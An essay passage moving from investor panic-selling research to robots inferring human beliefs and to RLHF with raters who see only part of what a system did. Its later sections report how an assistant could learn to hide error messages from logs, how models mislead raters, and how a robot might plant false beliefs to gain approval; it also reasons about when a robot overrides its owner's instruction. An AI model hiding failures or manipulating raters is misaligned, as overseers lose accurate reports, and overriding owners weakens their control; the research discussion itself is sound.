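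The differences between the groups are small, however, and optimists had more shares to sell. Optimists and neutrals both sold about 1.5 per cent of what they held, and pessimists sold 1 per cent. Optimists also lost more money in the crash because they held more shares, so fear or a dislike of losses could have produced a similar pattern. Many sales took place before the March survey, so some people may have adopted a gloomy forecast after selling, perhaps to justify the sale.

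All three groups sold far less than Merton's model predicts. The expected advantage of shares over cash fell by about 4 points between the February and March surveys, after allowing for a fall of about 1 point in the return on one-year government debt. With A at 4, investors should have cut the fraction of their portfolios in shares by about 25 points. They cut it by about 1 point through trading, and most people whose forecasts became much gloomier sold nothing. Falling prices reduced the fraction further, but a 20 per cent fall would only take a portfolio from 67 per cent in shares to 62.

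### Expecting recent returns to continue

A fall in prices may lead investors to expect further falls because of extrapolation, the tendency to expect recent returns to continue. *Model-free and Model-based Learning as Joint Drivers of Investor Behavior* (Barberis and Jin, 2023) cites a 2014 study by Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer, who found that individual investors' forecasts depend strongly on recent returns. Actual returns, however, show little tendency to repeat.

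Suppose an investor forecasts next month's return by giving a weight of 0.5 to last month's return, 0.3 to the month before and 0.2 to the month before that. If the market has returned 3, −2 and then −10 per cent over the past three months, she expects −5 per cent. If it then rises by 8 per cent, her next forecast is 0.6 per cent. An observer who knew her rule could predict that she would be ready to buy again only after prices had recovered somewhat.

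Whether a seller like this is rational depends on the observer's standard. Selling is practically rational if she expects to lose 5 per cent next month and can sell at little cost, but her forecast is epistemically irrational if it rests only on recent prices. Barberis (2018) explains in *Psychology-based Models of Asset Prices and Trading Volume* that returns have tended to be higher when share prices were low relative to earnings and dividends. A fall in prices alone is therefore a poor reason to expect another.

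An investor may also have had better evidence than the price chart. In March 2020, she could have lowered her forecast because she read about rising infections and closing businesses. If she gave that news reasonable weight, her forecast would be epistemically rational, and her sale could meet both standards. An observer who saw only that her forecast fell after prices did could not tell whether she was responding to the news or extrapolating from prices. Giglio and colleagues took no position on whether their respondents' forecasts were rational.

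An extrapolator can fail both standards if she sells more than her forecast justifies. In Merton's model, an investor who expects shares to return even slightly more than cash should keep some shares. The average respondent in March expected 1.3 per cent from shares, when one-year government debt paid 0.4 per cent. That forecast would justify selling some shares, but not all. Selling for good would also be hard to justify if she was saving for a distant retirement and expected shares to return 7 per cent a year over the next decade.

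Not all investors extrapolate from falling prices. Of those who expected a negative return in February 2020, 63 per cent had raised their forecasts by March, after prices had fallen. Judging by the percentages, this group contained only about 32 people, and extreme answers tend to become less extreme when people answer again. But it makes sense that someone who had predicted a crash would think the worst was over once it had happened.

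### How common panic selling is, and what it costs

Most investors who sell in a falling market keep some of their shares. Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Investors Freak Out?*, studied those who sell nearly everything, using records of 298,556 American households at a large brokerage firm from 2003 to 2015. They counted a panic sale when a household's shareholdings lost at least 90 per cent of their value within a month and its net sales equalled at least half of the holdings' starting value. The second condition excludes households whose holdings lost value only because prices fell.

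About 0.1 per cent of households made a panic sale in an ordinary month, compared with 0.31 per cent in October 2008, at the height of the financial crisis. Over the 13 years, 9 per cent of households made at least one panic sale, and four-fifths of those made only one. Most had small accounts, with a median balance of about $27,600 just before the sale.

Most panic sales happened outside market panics. Elkind and colleagues identified the ten months with the highest rates of panic selling, nearly all of which coincided with well-known market shocks. Those months contained 4,455 of the 36,374 panic sales, or 12 per cent. The definition of a panic sale depends on how much a household sold and how quickly, so it also covers someone who sold her shares in a calm month to buy a house.

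What people did after selling gives some clue to their reasons. In about 40 per cent of panic sales, the household returned to the market within five months, buying back at least half of what it had sold. Few of these sellers can have needed the money for a house. They may have expected the fall to be brief, or sold in fright and then calmed down. In another 31 per cent of cases, the household had not returned by the end of 2015. These sellers may have needed cash, remained pessimistic about the market or come to dislike shares, but those who sold in late 2015 had little time to return.

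The cost of selling depended on when people sold and how long they stayed out of the market. An investor who sold at the start of the financial crisis and waited 15 months avoided losing another 17 per cent, but waiting more than 34 months meant missing a recovery that would have more than made up for the losses. Investors who sold after March 2009 generally missed large gains because the market kept rising. While out of the market, the median seller earned nothing or lost money on whatever else was in the account.

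People who described their investment knowledge as excellent when they opened their accounts were overrepresented among panic sellers. In the ten crisis months, their share of the sellers was about twice their share of all investors. They may have trusted their own forecasts enough to act on them, as confident investors in the Vanguard survey did. They may also have taken bigger risks and been more frightened by the losses. Elkind and colleagues had no record of what the sellers believed.

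A neural network used investors' circumstances, past trades and market conditions to predict panic sales a month ahead. It correctly identified about 70 per cent of the people who went on to make a panic sale and 81 per cent of those who did not. But panic sales are so rare that only about one warning in 200 would be correct, so a system that acted on every warning would mostly bother people who had no intention of selling.

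### Other reasons to sell

Cash needs and forced sales are especially hard to separate from pessimism because all three become more common in a crisis. In a recession, people lose their jobs, and some then sell shares to pay the rent. Others have borrowed money to buy shares, and their broker may sell the shares without asking if prices fall too far. Someone in either position could expect a quick recovery and still end up selling at the bottom. The Vanguard surveys and the brokerage records don't identify these sales, so they can't show how many there were.

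An investor might also sell because she has become less tolerant of risk. In Merton's model, doubling her risk aversion, A, reduces the share of her wealth she should keep in shares by as much as halving their expected advantage over cash. If she expects shares to return 4 percentage points more than cash and A is 4, she should keep 25 per cent of her wealth in them. She should keep 12.5 per cent if the advantage falls to 2 points, or if A rises to 8 and her forecast stays the same. Doubling the variance she expects would also halve her holding, so she might sell because shares seem riskier, without expecting a lower return.

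Giglio and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which John Ameriks and colleagues measured risk aversion by asking people to choose between lotteries. Risk aversion differed too little between people to explain why portfolios follow forecasts so weakly. But the survey measured risk aversion only once, so it does not show whether people become more risk-averse during a crash.

A dislike of losses might make an investor sell to avoid losing more, or keep her shares because selling would make the loss final. Elkind and colleagues note that investors often hold on to shares that have lost money, a tendency called the disposition effect, and describe it as nearly the opposite of panic selling. Loss aversion alone therefore doesn't predict a sale. The observer would also have to know which loss the investor was trying to avoid.

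Barberis and Jin offer an explanation in which people can trade without consulting a forecast. They suggest that investors combine two ways of learning. Model-based learning estimates how likely different returns are and works out what to do. Model-free learning, which resembles habit, only records how well each action has turned out. If we leave out later rewards, it updates the value of an action by the rule

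new value = old value + α × (reward received − old value),

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose an investor values keeping 80 per cent of her money in shares at 5, and keeping 40 per cent in shares at 3. She keeps 80 per cent in shares and loses 10. If α is 0.2, the value of that choice falls to 5 + 0.2 × (−10 − 5) = 2. She now has a reason to prefer 40 per cent, although she has made no prediction about the market.

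Barberis and Jin use these two systems to explain why people's portfolios follow their stated forecasts so weakly. An investor's answer to a survey about expected returns comes only from her model-based system, which reacts strongly to recent returns, so her forecast drops after a crash. Her trades depend on both systems, and the model-free one changes slowly because it updates its estimate only for the action she has just tried. This slow learning would also explain why returns people experienced many years ago still affect how much they invest in shares.

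The explanation is plausible, but Barberis and Jin built their model to account for patterns that other researchers had already found. The model predicts that confident people's portfolios follow their forecasts more closely, which is true. Taxes, inattention and infrequent trading can also explain much of the gap between people's forecasts and their portfolios. Model-free learning is slow, so it accounts better for the many people who did nothing in March 2020 than for the few who suddenly sold everything.

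### The market fall of April 2025

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on imports from most countries, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost 12 per cent in four trading sessions, according to NBC San Diego's *Retail investors are running head first into this topsy-turvy market* (2025). Most individual investors did not trade. *Tariffs tanked the stock market. Did investors panic and sell?* (De Visé, 2025) reported that 8.4 per cent of Vanguard's self-directed clients traded between 3 and 9 April. About 97 per cent of the company's account-holders had made no trade that year by mid-April, which is roughly normal according to IBJ's *While tariffs roil Wall Street, individual investors stay in stocks* (2025).

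Those who did act were often buying. The bank JPMorgan estimated that individual investors bought $40 billion more in shares than they sold that month, a record according to Advisor Perspectives' *Buying the Dip Still Works* (2025). InvestmentNews' *Retail traders rush to snap up tariff-shocked tech stocks* (2025) pointed out that individual investors were still pessimistic in surveys at the time. The buyers may have been an optimistic minority, or they may have expected a bad year followed by a good decade. In June, most investors polled in Gallup's *U.S. Investors Braced for More Market Volatility* (2025) thought the worst was still to come, but most also still considered shares a good way to save for retirement. This resembles the split between short-term and long-term forecasts in 2020.

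Investors' forecasts had started to fall before prices did. ThinkAdvisor's *Vanguard Finds Surprising Drop in Investor Sentiment* (2025) describes a survey that began on 11 February, eight days before the market peaked. The average forecast for the next year had dropped below 5 per cent, from 6 or 7 per cent throughout 2024. These investors can't have been extrapolating from the crash, because it hadn't happened yet. But the polls and the trading figures cover different people, so they don't show whether the investors who became gloomier in February were the ones who sold in April.

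### How much of a sale to attribute to pessimism

The panic-selling records show 4,455 panic sales in the ten crisis months. At the ordinary rate of 0.1 per cent of households a month, there would have been about 2,340, so nearly half were additional. Even if every additional seller had a gloomy forecast, a machine could attribute at most about half of the crisis sales to pessimism brought on by the crisis. The true proportion is probably lower, because job losses, forced sales and fear must account for some of the additional sales.

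The Vanguard figures can also be used to estimate how much an ordinary sale reveals about an investor's expectations. Suppose a machine knows that an investor has traded, and suppose that someone who expects a return of 1 per cent is equally likely to have bought or sold. On the Vanguard figures, someone who expects −5 per cent, like the pessimist in the stock example, would be about 9 percentage points less likely to have bought, so her chance of having sold would be 59 per cent. If one investor in ten is a pessimist and the rest expect 1 per cent, learning that an investor sold raises the probability that she is a pessimist from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent. With the invented chances of selling from the stock example, it would rise to 29 per cent.

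Even if the investor has told the machine that she expects to lose 5 per cent, her forecast may not be the reason she sold. Out of 100 such investors who trade, 59 sell, but 50 would have sold even if they had expected a gain of 1 per cent. The machine could therefore attribute only about 9 of the 59 sales, or 15 per cent, to pessimism. This assumes that the survey measures the real effect of forecasts on trades, that the effect is the same at every level of optimism, and that a pessimistic forecast never stops anyone from selling.

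The proportion of sales attributable to forecasts should be higher for investors who follow the market closely, trade often and are sure of their forecasts. Their portfolios followed their forecasts about three times as closely as the average investor's. If their forecasts also had three times the average effect on whether they bought or sold, 77 out of 100 pessimists who traded would sell, and the machine could attribute 27 of those sales, about a third, to their forecasts.

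## What a robot should do with an inferred belief

A robot that correctly infers what someone believes still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a woman hands her household robot a frying pan and tells it to put the pan in the dishwasher. The robot's inventory lists the pan as bare cast iron, which rusts in a dishwasher. She presumably wants the pan clean and still usable, so the robot infers that she thinks it is dishwasher-safe.

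The robot could use this belief to predict what she will do next. It could also tell her about the inventory, ask her about the pan, or wash the pan by hand, which is what she would want if the inventory is right. Or it could conclude that the inventory is wrong.

### When each response fits

Prediction is enough when the robot only has to share a space with her. If she were loading the dishwasher herself, the robot could predict that she would turn towards it rather than the sink, and keep out of her way. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) similarly hypothesizes that a car will be safer and more efficient if its software estimates other drivers' intentions and aggressiveness and plans with those estimates. But people also react to what a robot does. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Dragan described cars that get stuck trying to merge onto a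 highway. Their software predicts that the traffic will keep coming and finds no gap, although drivers might slow down if the cars edged forward.

Telling her about the inventory is appropriate when she may not know what it lists and has time to use the information. An experienced cook who has mixed up two pans would reasonably find a lecture on cast iron condescending. Or she may know that the pan will rust and not mind, because she plans to strip and re-season it. The robot can mostly avoid condescending to her by giving the evidence for its belief ("the inventory lists this pan as cast iron") and dropping the subject once she has answered.

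In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) discusses cars that explain their manoeuvres or prepare a driver to take control. She would measure progress by whether drivers understand, rely on the car appropriately and can do what is required in time. By that standard, a warning fails if the driver doesn't take it in, even if it is accurate.

The robot should ask the woman when she may know something it doesn't and her answer would change what it does. It should act on her aim instead of her command when the aim is clear, the robot is better informed and there is no time to talk. Internal-to-real transfer, which does this, suited the lunar lander because a player would have crashed while answering a question. The robot should revise its own belief when she is in a better position to know, for instance because she bought a new pan yesterday.

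### When asking beats overriding

The robot often won't know whether it or the woman is mistaken. In this invented example, the penalty for a rusted pan is 10 points. If the pan is new and dishwasher-safe, the penalty for washing it by hand is 4, because that takes longer and needlessly ignores her instruction. The penalty for asking her is 1, for the interruption. If she is right, she confirms the instruction and the robot obeys. If she is wrong, the question leads her to notice her mistake 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise she insists and the pan rusts, so the average penalty for asking when she is wrong is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.

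| Robot's action | Cost if she is mistaken | Cost if the robot is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 10 | 0 |
| Override (wash by hand) | 0 | 4 |
| Ask | 3 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that she is the one who is mistaken. The expected cost is 10q for obeying, 4(1 − q) for overriding and 1 + 2q for asking. Asking beats overriding when

1 + 2q < 4(1 − q), or q < 0.5.

Asking is better than obeying when q, the chance that she is mistaken, is above 0.125. The robot should therefore ask if it puts q between 0.125 and 0.5.

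To work out q, the robot has to treat her instruction as evidence about the pan. Suppose it was 90 per cent sure of the inventory before she spoke. If the pan were cast iron, she would rarely forget, and would ask for the dishwasher only 5 per cent of the time. If it were new, she would ask for the dishwasher 80 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule gives

q = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.36.

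The inventory is now more likely to be wrong than right. Asking has the lowest average loss, at 1.72, compared with 2.56 for overriding and 3.6 for obeying. A robot that ignored the evidence in her instruction would have kept q at 0.9 and overridden someone who was probably right.

If a guest gave the same instruction, the robot should instead wash the pan by hand and mention why. A guest who has never seen the pan might ask for the dishwasher 80 per cent of the time whatever the pan was made of, so the request is no evidence about the material and q stays at 0.9.

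The thresholds also depend on the penalties and on how well questions work. If the woman strongly dislikes being overruled, and a needless override carries a penalty of 8, asking is better than overriding until q reaches 0.7. If a question always made her notice her mistake, the original threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. If the robot has already asked about every plate and she is losing patience, a question might carry a penalty of 3. Asking would then never be best, and the robot should switch from obeying to overriding when q reaches about 0.29.

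A critic may object that a robot shouldn't calculate when to overrule its owner, because its model of her may be wrong. If its designers never considered that the pan might have been replaced with a dishwasher-safe one, the robot would override her every time. Better thresholds for overriding her can't solve this problem. Designers can limit the damage by letting her make an instruction final and by making the robot prefer overrides she can undo, such as washing the pan by hand, since she can still put it in the dishwasher afterwards.

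### Acting in order to learn about someone

A robot can also learn about a person by acting and watching how she reacts. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Dragan described research by the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh on a self-driving car trying to change lanes in front of another car. The other driver may be defensive and let it in, or aggressive and refuse. Watching doesn't help, because both kinds of driver go straight ahead in much the same way, so an overcautious car could stay alongside indefinitely. Sadigh's car nudges towards the other car to see whether the driver slows down. If she does, the software raises its estimate that she is defensive, and the car can change lanes.

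*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) cites a 2016 paper on this subject by Sadigh, Shankar Sastry, Sanjit Seshia and Dragan, *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*. An example with invented numbers shows why the nudge is worthwhile. Suppose defensive and aggressive drivers are equally common, and that a defensive driver slows for a nudge 80 per cent of the time and an aggressive one 20 per cent. If the driver slows, the probability that she is defensive rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and if she doesn't, it falls to 0.2. The nudge serves the same purpose as the free loan in the stock example.

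*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) tested such a method in simulated driving. A car that actively probed a driver's wants and internal model did better than one that learned only by watching. The method assumes that the driver doesn't change, which is doubtful because a nudge may startle her or make her less willing to yield next time. Feng argues that a car that interacts with people helps shape the behaviour it observes, so how far established findings about drivers apply depends on how the car obtained its observations. A nudge also puts the driver at some risk without her consent. It is justified only if the car can back out safely and her reaction would change the car's plan.

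The household robot could try something similar by carrying the pan slowly towards the sink and waiting for an objection. If the woman says nothing, she may agree, or she may not have been looking. Feedback used to train AI systems can be ambiguous in the same way.

### Raters who see only part of what a system did

Many AI developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, software fits a reward function to their choices, and the developers train the system to score highly on that function. The standard method assumes that the people saw everything the system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people see only part of it.

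In their model, a rater sees observations o, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the events that produced them. If G is the value to her of what really happened, she prefers o to o′ with probability

σ(β(E[G | o] − E[G | o′])), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

This is noisy rationality applied to what she believes happened. E[G | o] is the value she expects after seeing o, averaged over her beliefs.

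In one example, an assistant has to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards. The user sees only a log, and the assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If it adds the command and the installation fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, so the user may think the assistant never tried to install it.

Suppose, with invented values, that success is worth 6 to her, not trying 0, a failure with a visible error −5 and a hidden failure −6, and that half of all attempts succeed. With errors visible, an attempt is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 on average, and she rates it correctly. With errors hidden, an attempt is worth 0. But if she thinks that only one silent log in ten conceals a failure and the rest mean the assistant didn't try, she values a silent log at −0.6, and an attempt with errors hidden seems to her to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7. RLHF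 would therefore train the assistant to hide errors. Visible errors would look better to her only if she thought that more than five in six silent logs concealed a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A system shows it if it makes the rater overestimate its results by more than the best possible policy would, and so looks better to her than that policy. The system doesn't have to intend to deceive. The opposite problem is overjustification, where a system gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating its results. Their example is a PhD student who spends all of a weekly meeting proving how much work he has done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

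Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly the best over those that are. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that feedback is unlimited, and that raters choose according to the formula. Real people don't choose that way, but Lang and colleagues expect the practical problems to be at least as bad.

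*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites some evidence from real people too. In a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, language models misled people who had limited time or ability to check answers and programs, so that they overestimated how well the models had performed.

### Recovering a rater's aims from mistaken ratings

If developers knew what the rater believed, they could look for values of G that explain her choices given those beliefs. In the CUDA example, they would treat her rating of a silent log as one part hidden failure and nine parts not trying, whatever had happened. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters on four versions of two installation tasks. Ordinary RLHF didn't find the best policy in any of them. The version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attribute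 one of the three to luck.

The method can fail even when developers know her beliefs exactly. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. Her ratings therefore reveal only the average value she places on these two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. A reward function could fit all her ratings while valuing success with hidden errors very highly and success with visible errors correspondingly little. An assistant trained on that function would have a reason to hide errors. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

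Lang and Forré describe a rater's belief as a list of features that she thinks are present, each to some degree, because nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events. Her rating is the sum of these features, weighted by how much she likes each one. In an early experiment they cite, people watching video of a simulated robot hand sometimes gave it positive feedback because they thought it was grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew what they believed could credit that feedback to grasping, the behaviour they meant to reward.

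Another of their examples concerns a programmer who rates code and misses a security flaw. In a simplified version with invented ratings, she gives 4 to a valid piece of code without noticing its flaw. If she never notices a flaw in anything she rates, her ratings are consistent with her placing any value on flaws, even a positive one, and a system trained on them might learn to add flaws. Suppose she then rates another valid piece, notices its flaw and gives it −6. A developer who knows which flaw she noticed can infer that she values validity at 4 and a flaw at −10, and can correct the first rating from 4 to −6.

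Lang and Forré prove that mistaken ratings are enough to recover a rater's aims if, among other things, the examples are varied enough. In particular, she must at least sometimes notice every kind of problem that can occur. They also prove that developers can replace her exact belief model with a more flexible one that can represent everything the exact model can, provided the ratings still leave no ambiguity about her aims.

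Lang and Forré suggest building such a model with the internal representations of a large AI model as the features. A second version of the AI model would stand in for the rater's understanding. Developers could prompt it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version in the hope that it misses the same things the rater does. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and haven't tested it. They point out that a prompt may change what a model writes without changing how it represents a situation internally.

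A model of what raters miss could also help a system learn which failures it can hide without being penalised. If the model is right, the system gains nothing by hiding a failure, because the developer scores the failure at its true value. But if the model wrongly predicts that the rater noticed a failure, the developer will treat her good rating as approval of it.

### Ratings that depend on what happens next

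A rater who sees everything in a short clip may still be wrong about what will follow it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should quickly reach a treasure on a grid. In one clip, the robot takes a single step to the left edge. In the other, it takes two steps elsewhere. If each step scores −1, the first clip scores −1 and the second −2. But a rater who thinks the left edge is a dead end may sensibly prefer the second clip, while one who thinks the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer the first.

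Marklund and Van Roy propose that people score a clip by

r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + V(s_T).

The r terms are the rewards within the clip, and V(s_T) is the further reward the person expects from the situation in which the clip ends. Suppose the person who believes in wrapping expects another 9 points from the left edge and 6 from where the other clip ends. She scores the clips 8 and 4, so she chooses the first. If she thought the left edge was a dead end worth only 2 more points, she would score the first clip 1 and choose the second.

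The simplest way to separate her goal from her belief is to show her two clips that end on the same square. V is then the same for both, so only the rewards can affect her choice. After learning the rewards, the developer can infer V from her choices between clips with different endings.

Earlier methods don't separate the two. The most common one ignores V, so a robot using it can mistake a promising position for something she wants in itself. Another scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one available. If a robot using this method knew that the grid doesn't wrap and assumed she knew it too, it would have to invent a large reward at the left edge to explain her choice.

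Marklund and Van Roy prove that a reward function recovered with their model matches her preferences over complete futures, even if her beliefs about the environment are wrong. Their main assumptions are that some reward function represents those preferences, that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it, and that the effects of a clip eventually fade in these imagined futures.

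This doesn't contradict the finding that behaviour can't separate beliefs from wants, because a person comparing clips judges outcomes as well as actions. Her comparisons therefore give the developer information that her own actions wouldn't.

A test of the model used a grid of 25 squares and two simulated people who both wanted the robot in the top right corner. One knew that the robot couldn't pass through walls, and the other thought that it could leave one edge of the grid and reappear at the opposite edge. The model recovered their shared goal from either person's choices between pairs of clips, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips in each pair ended on the same square.

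The test favoured the software, because the simulated people chose by the same formula that the software assumed. The model also assumes that the rater sees everything in the clip. Marklund and Van Roy suggest combining it with Lang and colleagues' approach, so that developers could allow for raters' mistakes about what has happened as well as what will happen next.

Once developers have separated r from V, they can train the system on r and let it make its own forecasts. A chess player may often prefer clips in which her side captures the queen, but only because she expects the capture to help her win. A system trained on r would pass up the capture if it led to a loss.

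### Making people easier to satisfy

A system rewarded when people are pleased can also earn reward by changing what they believe. Suppose the household robot is rewarded whenever the woman likes the state of her kitchen. It could persuade her that every pan rusts within a year, and she would be content with pans it had ruined. A perfect model of her beliefs would let developers interpret her ratings correctly, but it would not undo the false belief.

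Robots can influence beliefs without saying anything, because people draw conclusions from what they see a robot do. Dragan said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that her group had used Bayes' rule to predict these conclusions. Their robot then chose the actions that would make a person most confident of the truth about it, such as its driving style. A robot rewarded for people's approval could use the same calculation to lead them towards a falsehood that increased their approval.

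One response is to let robots influence people's beliefs only with true information. This rules out the story about rust, but a robot could still mention only the facts that serve its objective. Developers can also check the results directly, for example by inspecting the pans. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap ratings from people with a partial view with more expensive ratings from people who see everything. They also suggest letting raters question the system about what it did, but this works only if developers can get the system to reveal what it knows, which was an unsolved problem at the time.
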